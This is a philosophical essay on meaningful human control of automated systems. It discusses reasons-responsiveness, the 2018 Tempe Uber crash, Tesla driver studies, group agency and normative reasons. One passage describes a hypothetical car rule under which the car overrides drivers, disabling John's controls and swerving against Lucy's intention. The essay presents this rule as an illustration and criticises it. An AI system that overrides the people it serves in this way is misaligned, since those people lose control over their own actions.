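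Leaving the clause out makes the requirement easier to test, which matters because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted one that people could design for. Engineers can check a conditional by changing the inputs and seeing what the system does, but it is far harder to verify that something happened for a particular reason. Without the clause, neither condition guarantees the other. The ward with the one good pharmacist is weakly reactive on nights when it doesn't track, and the ward with the crashing pump tracks kidney function without reacting to it as a reason.

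Tracking also depends on the surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful human control if it had a lane that cyclists never entered. The lane would not change the car, but it would make the situations in which the car would fail more remote, and that can be enough to make the conditionals true. It would not affect weak reactivity, which requires only a single scenario, however remote.

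### Designing and testing for tracking

A requirement on total output gives engineers little idea of what to build. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, who included engineers, computer scientists and philosophers, therefore brainstormed and settled on four properties that a system of people and software should have. Their paper, *Meaningful human control*, illustrates these properties with automated cars and software that scores recorded job interviews.

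The first is an explicit account of the morally significant situations the system is meant for. Car makers already specify the roads and weather in which their automation can work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want designers to specify where it *ought* to work too, since a hammer can be used as a weapon but shouldn't be. The second is that people and software have compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits. It is dangerous when the driver assumes that the car is in control while the car's software treats the driver as in control.

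Third, people need enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility. Nobody should have authority over tasks they cannot do, or responsibility for tasks they have no authority over. A manager who signs off on the software's choice of candidates without assessing anyone has the final say only formally. Fourth, what the software does should be linked to what people decided in two ways. People who make a morally significant decision should be aware of their responsibility when they make it, and an investigator should be able to trace any outcome back to the decisions that led to it.

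These proposals come from a design exercise and do not strictly follow from the tracking condition. Notably, most of them concern the connections between people and software. On the view that only the output matters, any part of the system could make the change, but someone building the system has to consider which part does.

Other researchers have tried to quantify tracking. *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (2025) represents each person's reasons, such as obeying traffic law or travelling in comfort, as a function that scores the paths a car might take. Adjustable weights set each person's priority, and another term lowers a path's score if it leaves out somebody's reasons. The method is meant for everyday conflicts, such as an empty junction where the legal course is not the most comfortable one. A high score shows that a path suits the reasons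 in one scene, but tracking also requires the path to change when the reasons do. *CARE-Drive* (2026) comes closer to testing this by checking whether the decisions of driving models that interpret images and text respond systematically to explicitly stated human reasons.

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) studies the driver and the automation together. In a simulator, people overtake on a two-way road while the car controls its speed and part of the steering. In one version, the driver and the automation steer at the same time, and each senses the force the other applies to the wheel. In the other, they hand control back and forth. The study combines measurements of drivers' behaviour with questionnaires about how much control they feel they have.

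*User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence from real roads. The researchers reused interviews with 103 people who were trying out a test version of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software, which steers, accelerates and brakes but needs constant supervision. They kept 99 after quality checks. A program searched the transcripts for places where a word for a driving task, such as "brake", came shortly before a word about safety or trust. The researchers then judged from each passage whether the car had done what the driver wanted and how the driver felt about it.

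The car had not tracked the drivers' reasons in any of the 37 passages where they described feeling unsafe, or in 13 of the 54 where they described feeling safe. Similarly, it had tracked their reasons in 22 of the 24 passages where they expressed trust, but in only one of the ten where they expressed a lack of it.

The link between feeling unsafe and a failure of tracking is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers took both from the same remark. For example, a driver who complains that the car brakes too late is reporting both a failure and a worry. Suryana and colleagues also acknowledge that they considered only the driver's reasons, not those of other road users.

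The 13 passages in which drivers felt safe anyway are more informative. One driver described braking by hand whenever the car approached a stop sign too fast, and reported never having felt unsafe. Suryana and colleagues count this as a failure of tracking, since the car did not slow down as the driver expected. But the car and driver together did slow down, and for the driver's reason, so anyone who looks at the output of the whole system should count it as a success. Some of these drivers may have felt safe because the whole system was tracking their reasons even when the car was not. This does not explain every case, since another driver was just impressed that the car kept picking lanes that turned out to be faster.

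### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber's self-driving division had equipped with its own driving software. An operator sat behind the wheel, with instructions to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras.

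| Seconds before impact | What the sensors and software registered | What the car and operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Nothing yet | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman and labels her a vehicle | The car continues at 44 mph |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Laser sensors label her by turns an unknown object and a vehicle | No response |
| 2.6 | The label changes to bicycle | No response |
| 1.5 | An unknown object is partly in the car's lane | The software plans to steer around it |
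| 1.2 | A bicycle is directly in the car's path | The software recognises an emergency and holds off braking for one second |
| About 1 | The same | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The bicycle is still in the car's path | An alarm sounds and the software begins a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The same | The operator turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

For more than four seconds, the system failed to respond correctly to the facts. Each time the software changed its label for the woman, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also made no provision for people who cross away from a crosswalk. Such crossings were foreseeable, since Uber trained its operators to expect them and its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

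The failure in the last 1.2 seconds was different. The software had now identified the hazard, though it still classified the woman as a bicycle. But whenever avoiding a crash would take very hard braking, Uber's design imposed a one-second delay to give the software time to check the hazard and the operator a chance to take over. The software did not warn the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake as hard as Uber allowed only if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently, instead of braking hard to make the impact less severe.

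Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the delay because false alarms might set off extreme and needless manoeuvres, so the delay was itself a response to a human reason. In Nozick's terms, Uber's guard against detecting nonexistent dangers made the car worse at responding to real ones.

The design left the reaction to the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had between two and four seconds to notice the woman and start responding in time to prevent the crash, but this operator had about one second. The software had registered the hazard and was delaying its response so that the operator could act, but she did not know there was a hazard. If the output of the whole system is what counts, the system failed to react, although the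 software did what Uber had designed it to do.

The same system was probably weakly reactive. Nineteen minutes before the crash, the software signalled that it was disengaging, and the operator took the wheel three seconds later. With the same software and procedures, an operator who was watching the road would probably have seen the woman and braked. One such scenario is enough for weak reactivity, so a system can meet that condition and still fail to track the reason when someone's life depends on it.

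This assumes that the operator's distraction could vary while the system stayed the same, which there is some reason to doubt. The NTSB calls prolonged distraction a typical effect of supervising automation, and notes that people become worse at catching failures as failures become rarer. Uber had used two people in each car until the autumn before the crash, when it gave one person both jobs, and its supervisors rarely looked at footage from the cameras facing the operators. If this arrangement tended to produce inattentive operators, a scenario with an attentive one shows the system at its best and is little evidence of how it usually worked.

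Other scenarios clearly involve a different system. The Volvo came with its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the rest. These results are a strong argument against switching the braking off, but they are not evidence that the system on the road that night could react, because the braking was not part of that system.

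After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay, left Volvo's braking on and put a second operator back in the car. The city of Tempe replaced a brick path on the central reservation, which looked like a walkway, with rocks. Judged by tracking, the rocks count as an improvement along with the new software, because they make it less likely that someone will step out in front of a car that can't respond adequately.

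### A change that is nobody's action

When the badly formatted kidney result crashes the pump, the patient avoids a harmful dose without anyone having acted. Critics can object that the view makes such cases normal. A change in output need not be anyone's action, and Fischer and Ravizza's theory concerns responsibility for actions. In their theory, a mechanism is always some agent's way of deciding, but the combined behaviour of a nurse, a pump and a database is not.

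Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can reply that tracking was not meant to settle who is responsible. They leave that to tracing, their separate requirement that at least one person be in a position to understand the system and their own accountability for it. They compare a system that tracks reasons without meeting this requirement to a brainwashed person, who may respond very well to reasons that are someone else's.

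Tracing can also reach back in time. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes and still be responsible for the crash, because they chose to drink before driving. Similarly, the person who answers for a system's output need not have been present when the system produced it.

Keeping the two conditions apart helps make sense of the Tempe crash, where the system failed to track reasons but there were people who could answer for it. The operator had learned about the software's limitations in training, and the NTSB ruled out a lack of knowledge as a factor. It found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road, and that Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight were among the contributing factors. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would probably put more weight on Uber, since they want designers to find out whether people are able and motivated in practice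 to do the job assigned to them. The people who decided to rely on a single, rarely checked operator were better placed than she was to foresee what might go wrong.

The reply works for responsibility but gives up the claim that the output is an action. Tracing can identify someone who must answer for what the system did without showing that this person, or anyone else, did it. That may be all engineers and regulators need. Weak reactivity requires more, because the different outcome has to come about for the reason in question, and a matching output isn't enough, as the crashing pump shows. The obvious repair is to count a change only if it comes from something that is there *because* of the reason, as a dosing threshold is there because the drug can harm people with weak kidneys. But a threshold has such a purpose only because someone gave it one, and on a hospital ward that is often a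 committee or a department rather than a single person.

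## The view that the organisation is the agent that reacts

When a committee sets the kidney threshold in the dosing software, people say that the hospital set it. Many philosophers take such statements literally and hold that some organisations are agents in their own right, so "the hospital would have withheld the dose" can be true in much the same way as "the nurse would have withheld the dose". This view would help with the queue that no single nurse could stop, because the hospital could have run it differently.

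The view is only interesting if what a hospital decides can differ from what the people in it decide.

### A vote that goes against the voters

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue for such a difference in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. Their argument starts from a puzzle about voting. In an invented example, a hospital committee of Asha, Ben and Carla must decide whether a low kidney result should block the standard dose until a pharmacist has reviewed it. They agree that the hospital should adopt the block if and only if the build-up of the drug is dangerous and pharmacists can review blocked doses quickly at night.

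| | Is the build-up dangerous? | Are night reviews quick enough? | Adopt the block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not. If the committee votes only on the block, it rejects the block. If it votes on the two premises and then applies the agreed rule, it adopts a block that Ben and Carla both oppose. The same three people with the same opinions can therefore give the hospital either policy, depending on the procedure.

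List (2023), in *Do group agents have free will?*, describes a more extreme case. A firm's board agrees to install a safety device if the danger is serious, the device works and the firm can afford it. A majority of the board accepts each condition, but every member rejects one of them. If the board votes on each condition separately, it commits the firm to installing a device that no member thinks it should install.

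A cleverer voting rule won't remove the problem. Suppose the committee wants a rule that treats its members equally, decides every statement in the same way using only the votes on that statement, and always produces complete and consistent judgements. Two members accept each premise. If two votes are enough to accept a statement, the committee's judgements are inconsistent, because it accepts both premises but also accepts, by two votes, that it should *not* adopt the block. If two votes are not enough, the committee rejects the statement that the build-up is dangerous and must accept that it isn't, which only Carla believes. One vote must then be enough, so Asha's vote alone commits the committee to the block, even though the committee has rejected one of the conditions for it. List and Pettit proved a general theorem of this kind in 2002.

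A group can avoid the inconsistency by voting on the premises and deducing the conclusion from the results, whatever its members think of the conclusion. List and Pettit infer that a group's judgement on an issue is not, in general, the majority's judgement or any other simple summary of what its members think about that issue.

List and Pettit's argument is not about weak reactivity, but the example extends to it. Suppose new evidence shows that the build-up is harmless, and Ben accepts it. He now rejects both premises instead of one. Only Asha still thinks the build-up is dangerous, so the committee rejects the first premise and doesn't adopt the block. The hospital does otherwise because of the evidence, even though nobody has changed their mind about whether it should adopt the block. Asha is still for it, and Ben and Carla are still against it.

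This doesn't make the hospital an agent, since a simple program could combine the three sets of answers in the same way. An agent also needs something like aims and beliefs that guide what it does.

### How an organisation could have reasons of its own

In *The free will of corporations (and other collectives)*, Kendy Hess answers the objection that outside forces control corporations like puppets. She argues that some organisations meet two conditions for acting freely. They act from their own "actional springs", the philosopher Ish Haji's term for the states that move an agent to act, and from their own reasons-responsive mechanisms. The conditions resemble Fischer and Ravizza's, but Hess engages with versions by Haji and McKenna, who both doubted that collectives could meet them.

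Björnsson and Hess (2016), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, illustrate the idea with Acme, an imaginary chemical manufacturer that aims to be profitable and environmentally responsible. When Acme's board considers a new product, its members reason from Acme's commitments rather than their own. If the two aims conflict, the members may vote to drop the environmental one, even if they all care about the environment. Björnsson and Hess argue that these commitments function as beliefs and desires, because they respond to changes in the world and rationally shape what Acme does.

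Acme would probably weaken its environmental commitment if the clean version of a product turned out to be ruinously expensive. If the cost is a sufficient reason, this scenario fits weak reactivity, which doesn't require the reason to be moral. Hess describes a case closer to the hospital's, in which a corporation discovers that its new practices damage the environment and then rejects, modifies or affirms them. She doesn't use Fischer and Ravizza's terms there, but the discovery looks like receptivity, and rejecting or modifying the practices looks like reactivity. A corporation that affirms the practices continues them despite recognising the harm.

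Björnsson and Hess claim more than weak reactivity requires, since they say that Acme's actions respond to a variety of reasons, some of them morally relevant. List also claims more, arguing that a firm deciding whether to enter a new market really has both options open to it. List observes that Hess says little about whether an organisation could have done otherwise, and doesn't think it is enough that the firm would have chosen differently under different conditions. Weak reactivity concerns only what would happen under different conditions, so someone who accepts Fischer's theory doesn't need List's stronger claim.

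The requirement that a mechanism be the agent's own is a bigger problem for this view. In *Group Responsibility and Historicism*, Collins and de Haan (2023) say that organisations can be morally responsible but that Fischer and Ravizza's theory cannot apply to them. The theory requires agents to have come to see themselves as fair targets of praise and blame. Fischer and Ravizza argue that people who refuse to see themselves this way lose too much, because they cut themselves off from important relationships. Many companies don't care about such relationships and have commercial reasons never to accept responsibility, and Collins and de Haan think these companies commit the worst offences.

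This objection shows that the theory would wrongly excuse some organisations, but not that it can never apply to one. A hospital that investigates its mistakes and apologises for them might well meet the requirement of taking responsibility. The objection also does not apply to weak reactivity, which is a separate requirement.

### When a procedure carries the reaction

Hess's argument is about corporations, and List and Pettit's is about groups that form judgements together. Extending either argument to a rule inside dosing software is a further step, and a difficult one because the rule's output is fixed. Software that blocks a dose whenever the kidney result is below a threshold works much like a thermostat, and few people would say that a thermostat recognises a reason.

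Drivers rarely think about stopping at red lights, but they do it for a reason and would drop the habit if red came to mean "go". A blink doesn't depend on what a person believes in this way. Björnsson and Hess similarly allow that an organisation's belief may result from a misunderstanding or from a member abusing the system, but they say the belief must still belong to a system of states that responds to evidence.

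By analogy, the block is the hospital's reaction to a reason if the hospital keeps it because the drug harms patients with weak kidneys, and would change it on learning that the drug was safe for them. If the block would stay in place no matter what anyone learned about the drug, it is only a fixed output, even though it protects patients. Whether the block meets this criterion depends on what the hospital does over months, such as whether pharmacists review blocked doses and get the threshold corrected when it stops too many safe ones.

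When a rule sends a case to review, the review must be able to change the outcome. If the pharmacist approves every blocked dose without reading the case, the review only delays the drug. A real review lets the hospital respond to reasons that nobody considered when writing the rule, such as a patient's urgent need for the full dose, while a purely automatic block can respond only to dangers that somebody foresaw.

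According to Hess, members of an organisation can act on a corporate commitment without intending to or knowing that they do, provided they would not have acted as they did without that commitment. A nurse who waits because she can't continue past a screen may therefore be carrying out the hospital's decision.

Some rules come from outside the hospital. When someone imposes a belief on a corporation in violation of its own commitments, Hess compares that belief to the result of brainwashing or hypnosis. A supplier's overnight update that changes the threshold without the hospital's knowledge looks similar. Collins and de Haan would be slower to excuse the hospital. In one of their cases, an outside administrator makes a safety-conscious firm's committee vote only on premises. The committee approves shorter hours for safety engineers, later maintenance and higher output. Any two of these would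 have been safe enough, and no member supports all three, but together they lead to an accident that kills several workers. Collins and de Haan still hold the firm responsible, because it should have known what the three measures would do together. By the same reasoning, a hospital that could have checked the update but didn't might be responsible for its effects.

If changes of policy count as reactions, an organisation qualifies as reactive much more easily. The hospital's way of setting thresholds then stays fixed across scenarios, while the threshold itself can vary. After the Tempe crash, Uber removed the delay that had kept its car from braking. This is some evidence that the company could have reacted earlier if someone had pointed out the danger, but not that the car could have braked sooner that night.

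### Whether organisations grasp moral reasons

McKenna finds it highly doubtful that real corporations are sensitive to enough reasons to be morally responsible. This objection is mainly about receptivity. If McKenna is right, a corporation could still be weakly reactive, but it would lack guidance control.

Björnsson and Hess reply that an organisation can draw on human understanding without losing its independence. Acme can commit to treating employees and suppliers with proper regard, then ask its members, a committee or consultants whether it is doing so. A hospital is especially well placed to do this because it employs many people who think about harm to patients every day.

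The reply explains how an organisation could find out about moral reasons, but a critic may doubt that it could care about them. Björnsson and Hess answer that responsibility doesn't require the feeling of guilt, only what guilt or a similar attitude does, such as leading an agent to accept blame, compensate victims and change its ways. They acknowledge that some readers will reject this whole approach to moral agency because they find corporate guilt so implausible.

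In *A Second-Personal Account of Corporate Moral Agency*, Morrison, Mota and Wilhelm put less weight on whether a corporation can identify moral reasons for itself. They start from relationships and communication, and their central requirement is that a corporation be able to recognise the authority relations between itself and other moral agents. A hospital might do this by treating a patient's complaint as a demand it has to answer, and not just as data about a drug. This standard is more practical because patients can see whether a hospital answers them.

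### Whether the members do all the reacting

Critics also suspect that the hospital's reaction is just its members' reactions counted a second time. It was Ben who read the new evidence, and he could also have defeated the block at the start by pretending to think the build-up harmless. List mentions an argument by Lars Moen that nobody can adequately explain such strategic behaviour without looking at individuals. List accepts that some explanations must look at individuals, but denies that social science could do without group agents altogether.

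List's main reply relies on an account of causation in which an organisation's intention causes its action if the action would not have happened without the intention, and would still have happened with it in slightly different circumstances. These conditions have much the same form as the conditionals behind tracking. Members' opinions often don't meet them, because many combinations of opinions would have led to the same action, and a change in one person's vote rarely alters the result. In the case of the safety device, no member even shares the firm's judgement.

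The reply is less convincing for the drug committee, where each premise passes by a single vote and Ben's opinion about the danger decides the outcome. List allows that in such close cases the members' attitudes and the group's intention can both be causes. That is enough to show that the hospital reacted, but not that it alone did. Hess does not need to claim that only the hospital reacted, because she thinks members may remain responsible for what they contribute.

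Björnsson and Hess compare an organisation's members to the events in a person's brain. A person's decisions depend on those events, but the person remains in control as long as their own commitments largely shape how the events affect those decisions. The comparison is helpful up to a point, but a nurse, unlike a neuron, has opinions about the patient and can break the rule, resign or tell a newspaper.

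The dispute has since moved towards what kind of thing an organisation is. Hess (2023), in *Re-bunking corporate agency*, argues that the charge of double-counting rests on a misreading that ignores the metaphysics of corporate agents. Pankratz (2026), in *Corporate Agents with Emergent+ Capacities*, tries to fill in that part of Hess's position. Pankratz argues that an organisation can be grounded in its members and still be emergent in a sense, which roughly means that it can have capacities its members lack. If Pankratz is right, the fact that every reaction of the hospital depends on its staff does not imply that the staff did all the reacting.

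*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* approaches the question empirically, using US Supreme Court decisions. A majority of the judges sometimes supports a rationale although only a minority supports its stated premises. If the rationale and the premises had equal force in later cases, this would imply that the Court has a mind of its own. If the rationale had more force, the Court's mind would look reducible to its members' minds. A similar test could work for a hospital, by checking whether people follow the block, which most of the committee opposed, as firmly as policies that most of it supported.

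### Systems that span several firms

Many human-machine systems have no single organisation behind them. One firm may write the dosing software, another make the pump and a third run the laboratory. List distinguishes group agents from people who merely cooperate, such as fishermen who all limit their catch to preserve the stock. Collins and de Haan leave loose groupings aside because calling them agents is much more contentious.

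For Hess, an organisation's members are the people whose actions consistently shape its commitments and are shaped by them, whatever their job titles or contracts. Laboratory staff who work for a contractor but follow the ward's procedures every day may therefore be members of the hospital. A software firm that sells the same product to hundreds of hospitals probably isn't a member. The hospital can still act through that firm's software if it can inspect and change the threshold. If only the supplier can change it, the hospital can react only by working around the product or giving it up.

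A second case from Collins and de Haan shows how much depends on where an organisation's boundary lies. A new mining corporation gives its three departments their own budgets and broad autonomy. Each cuts costs under time pressure, and information moves between them too slowly to affect their decisions. Together the cuts erode the ground, and a dam collapses, killing dozens of people. No single department's cuts were necessary or sufficient for harm, but Collins and de Haan judge the corporation responsible.

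If three independent contractors had made the same cuts, there might be no agent responsible for the collapse as a whole. A defender of the view can reply that the two cases do differ, because the corporation could have changed how its departments communicated, while nobody was in a position to do that for the contractors. This seems right, but it means the view doesn't apply to systems spread across firms that nobody coordinates.

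### A dose that the nurse and the software both approve

Suppose a patient's kidney result is low, but the software proposes the standard dose anyway and the nurse confirms it. A separate procedure stops the pump from giving the dose until a pharmacist has reviewed it. The software and the nurse have both failed to react to the result. Views differ on whether anyone or anything else has reacted, and for two of them the answer depends on where the procedure came from.

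| Origin of the procedure | A human acts through the system | The whole system's output is the action | The organisation is the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chief pharmacist wrote it to protect patients with weak kidneys | The pharmacist reacted in advance | The system reacted | The hospital reacted, if it would revise the procedure on new evidence |
| A committee adopted it by voting on premises, though no member wanted it | No single person reacted | The system reacted | The hospital reacted, on the same condition |
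| It came as a supplier's default, and nobody at the hospital chose or reviews it | At most, someone at the supplier reacted | The system reacted | The hospital did not react, though the supplier may have |

These verdicts assume that the pump would have run if the kidney result had been normal. If the procedure had blocked every dose at that hour, blocking this one would not be a reaction to the patient's kidneys on any of the views.

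The organisational view has its clearest advantage when the committee adopts a block that no member wanted. Someone who thinks only humans act through the system can point out that the members chose to vote on premises, but none chose to withhold such doses. The output view counts the idle pump as a success but can't explain whose success it is.

The supplier's default protects this patient just as well, but on the organisational view the hospital has only been lucky. If the hospital discovered the default, examined the evidence and decided to keep it, the pump would behave exactly as before, but the hospital would count as withholding the next dose that the pump blocked.

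## What counts as a sufficient reason for a system to act differently

Weak reactivity requires a scenario in which a *sufficient* reason leads to a different outcome. If "sufficient" meant enough to make something happen, as when a sufficient weight breaks a shelf, the condition would be circular. Anything that made the system act differently would be a sufficient reason, so every system that can change at all would be weakly reactive. If someone tripped over an infusion pump's cable and unplugged it, the loss of power would count as a sufficient reason, and the pump would have reacted to it by stopping.

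The same mistake can also be used to excuse a system. After the drug harms a patient, a hospital might argue that the blood test can't have been a sufficient reason to withhold the dose, because nobody withheld it. If that argument were sound, no system could ever ignore a sufficient reason.

To avoid this, a definition has to say what makes a reason sufficient without mentioning how the system responds. Schroeder (2010) does this in *what makes reasons sufficient?*, where the reasons for an option are sufficient when they are at least as weighty as the reasons for the alternatives. If a patient has a mild infection and failing kidneys, the danger of the drug building up outweighs the benefit of a slightly faster cure. There is then sufficient reason to give a lower dose, even if every nurse on the ward always gives the full one.

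The definition of a sufficient reason can become circular again if the weights given to reasons come from the system being assessed. Dosing software, for example, might score every possible dose and propose the one with the highest score. If engineers take the weight of a reason from those scores, a sufficient reason is one that changes which dose scores highest, so the software will always respond to sufficient reasons. Someone else, such as a pharmacist, has to decide which blood results justify a lower dose, preferably before seeing what the software proposes. A hospital has the same problem if it lets its own procedure determine which reasons are sufficient, because it would then count as perfectly reactive just for following that procedure, even if the procedure is bad.

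### Moral reasons and reasons of cost

The weight of a reason also depends on the standard used to weigh it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* points out that different normative perspectives can give conflicting guidance about the same action. Suppose an insurer refuses to pay for an expensive antibiotic that a patient needs to survive. The refusal may be a sufficient reason to withhold the drug by the standards of the hospital's finance department, but it probably isn't a sufficient moral reason.

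For weak reactivity, the reason need not be moral. In their replies to critics, Fischer and Ravizza accept that a man too frightened to leave home for his daughter's wedding is reactive to reasons, because he would leave if the house were on fire. They think a mechanism that can react to one reason can react to any, so they hold that he could also have responded to the wedding.

A dosing system that reacts only to unpaid bills may likewise be weakly reactive, but it would fail the tracking condition, which concerns moral reasons. Suppose the software shows one warning when a patient's kidneys are weak and another when the insurer has refused to pay. The nurses have learned to click past both, and only the billing warning can stop the pump. The system withholds the drug from an uninsured patient with healthy kidneys and gives it to an insured patient whose kidneys are failing. Kidney function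 never affects its output, so it doesn't track the reason that matters most to its patients.

The example also makes it hard to extend Fischer and Ravizza's view of reactivity from people to machines, because a connection between the billing software and the pump does not connect the kidney warning to the pump.

Some reasons of cost are moral reasons. If a public hospital has a fixed budget, money it spends on one patient is unavailable for another, who may need it more. Whether a saving is a moral reason depends on how the hospital would otherwise use the money, and the software's price field doesn't record this.

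### Weakly and strongly sufficient reasons

Alfred Mele, who devised the case of the frightened man, thinks Fischer and Ravizza's theory wrongly implies that the man is responsible for staying at home. In *Revising Reasons Reactivity*, Waller (2014) tries to repair the theory by using a distinction between weakly and strongly sufficient reasons to refine its reactivity requirement.

This reconstruction of the distinction for systems relies on the most natural reading of the two terms. A reason is weakly sufficient if it is only just strong enough to justify acting differently, and strongly sufficient if it is much stronger than that. Either kind satisfies the original condition, so reacting to an overwhelming reason in one scenario is enough. The stricter condition would require the system to react, in at least one scenario, to a reason that is only just strong enough.

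Suppose the hospital's pharmacists judge the standard dose too risky for most patients once kidney function falls below 30 per cent of normal, but the software lowers the dose only below 5 per cent, when the kidneys have almost stopped working. The system meets the original condition because it lowers the dose for a patient at 4 per cent. It fails the stricter one unless a nurse or pharmacist would sometimes step in for a patient at, say, 25 per cent, for whom the software keeps the standard dose.

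This seems an improvement for a hospital, since most patients the drug endangers will not be at 4 per cent. It still requires only one scenario, but a more informative one. However, the strength of the reason must depend on how well it justifies a lower dose, not on how hard it is to get the system to respond. Otherwise 4 per cent would count as only just sufficient on this ward, because the software responds to no weaker reason, and the definition would be circular again.

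### Near and remote reasons

Other people besides pharmacists have reasons that bear on a dose. The nurse wants to finish a round, the hospital wants its procedure followed and the patient wants to get well. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) proposes a way to order such reasons.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio start from the fact that one action can have many explanations. A car may steer right because its driver intends to leave the motorway, which is part of a plan to get home, which is part of a plan to sleep well and do a good job the next day. They arrange these reasons on a scale by how closely they influence what the system does. Intentions to steer or brake are nearest, plans are further away, and a society's norms and values are the most remote. Remote reasons are usually more complex, and they affect behaviour through nearer ones.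 The scale also helps to identify whose reasons they are, since drivers typically have the nearest ones and governments express more remote ones through laws.

The scale is useful for finding conflicts, including those within one person. In 2016, a driver died when a Tesla on autopilot crashed into a lorry that its sensors had failed to recognise. The driver had wanted to leave the steering to the car and also to arrive safely. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio argue that the car responded to the first reason but was not designed to detect that it conflicted with the second. For example, the car did not slow down and stop when the driver ignored its warnings.

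As an illustration, they suggest a simple rule for future cars. The car ignores any reason that conflicts with a more remote one, then acts on the nearest reason left. In one story, Lucy insists on driving herself home in thick fog. The car lets her until it detects a wreck ahead, then swerves around it, because her intention to go straight on conflicts with her plan to get home safely. In another, John wants to drive past the same accident without helping. His car disables the controls, pulls over and tells him to put on his safety vest, because a legal duty to rescue is more remote than any of his plans.

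Remoteness is a poor measure of a reason's weight, so this rule would not make a good account of sufficiency. On that account, a reason is sufficient unless a more remote one opposes it. Suppose a nurse sees a patient struggling to breathe and presses the stop button on a pump, but a hospital rule requires every dose to finish within the hour to free the bed. The hospital rule is more remote than the nurse's intention, so a pump that followed the account would keep running. A defender could answer that the value of the patient's life is more remote still. The pump would then stop, but for the wrong reason, because the patient's life should outweigh the bed rule however remote either is.

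Mecacci and Santoni de Sio note that which reasons a system should track "remains a normative question" on which reasonable people may disagree. They don't claim that remoteness determines the answer, and they note that a different rule could give priority to the driver's freedom.

### Good reasons and the reasons that move people

Veluwenkamp (2022) objects that most of the items on this scale, such as intentions and plans, are not strictly reasons. The objection relies on the standard distinction between normative and motivating reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) roughly defines normative reasons as those that favour an action, and motivating reasons as those for which someone acts. In Veluwenkamp's example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain. If it isn't going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take it but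 no normative one.

A nurse who reads the wrong patient's blood test might confirm a dose. She has a motivating reason to give the drug, but the actual patient's poor kidney function is a normative reason not to. The system withholds the dose if it responds to the normative reason instead of following her intention.

Veluwenkamp argues that tracking must concern normative reasons, because the theory behind it, Fischer and Ravizza's, does. Their theory excuses an addict with an irresistible craving. The addict responds very well to motivating reasons, since he wants the drug, believes that taking it will satisfy the craving, and takes it, but he can't respond to the good reasons to stop. If responding to motivating reasons were enough for control, the theory would count him as in control.

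The argument fits weak reactivity particularly well, because if a motivating reason could be sufficient on its own, whatever moved the system would count, and the condition would be circular, as the example of the pulled plug showed. The reason in the first clause must therefore be normative, meaning that it really justifies a different outcome. The last clause then requires the system to produce that outcome *for that reason*, so the reason that justifies the change must also bring it about.

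Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, doubts that a system should always ignore bad reasons. It seems sensible for a self-driving car to refuse to run over a neighbour's flower bed for revenge. But Kozlovski finds it far from obvious that the car should refuse to take a gambling addict to a casino to gamble away a child's college fund, even though this is a terrible decision. One remedy Kozlovski considers is to specify in advance that the car must not evaluate its passengers' reasons for choosing a destination.

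Veluwenkamp's view can probably accommodate the case. The gambler may have no good reason to go to the casino, but the car's designers have a good reason not to build cars that judge where adults may go. A car that takes the gambler there could be responding to a normative reason, though not one of the gambler's. This reply depends on how much people's freedom to make bad choices is worth, which the distinction between the two kinds of reason doesn't settle.

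Veluwenkamp also raises a worry about the normative reading. On some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, every moral reason holds for everyone. If a dose would harm a patient, that is equally a reason for the nurse, the pharmacist and the software supplier to prevent it. So even if we know that a system responds to this reason, we can't tell whose reason it is responding to. This is a problem if tracking is meant to help identify who is responsible when a system does harm.

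Veluwenkamp considers three responses to this problem. Defenders of tracking could deny that all reasons hold for everyone, but they would then have to reject many moral theories. They could return to motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody, but then they could no longer rely on Fischer and Ravizza. Veluwenkamp prefers the third response, which is to assign responsibility through tracing alone.

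The worry largely doesn't apply to weak reactivity. The first clause of weak reactivity requires a sufficient reason for a different outcome, and danger to a patient can be a sufficient reason whether it is a reason for one person or for everybody. The worry matters mainly for the view that a human acts through the system, because anyone who holds that view still has to say which human reacted.

### A commander who breaks the law

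Motivating and normative reasons differ sharply in an example from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. A commander knows that her autonomous weapon cannot comply with the laws of armed conflict, but uses it in an unlawful attack and gains the military advantage she wanted.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that the weapon tracks the relevant reasons. It is insensitive to many morally important features of its surroundings, but it responds to the features the commander wants it to and carries out her wrongful purpose. They conclude that a system can be under meaningful human control and still do wrong.

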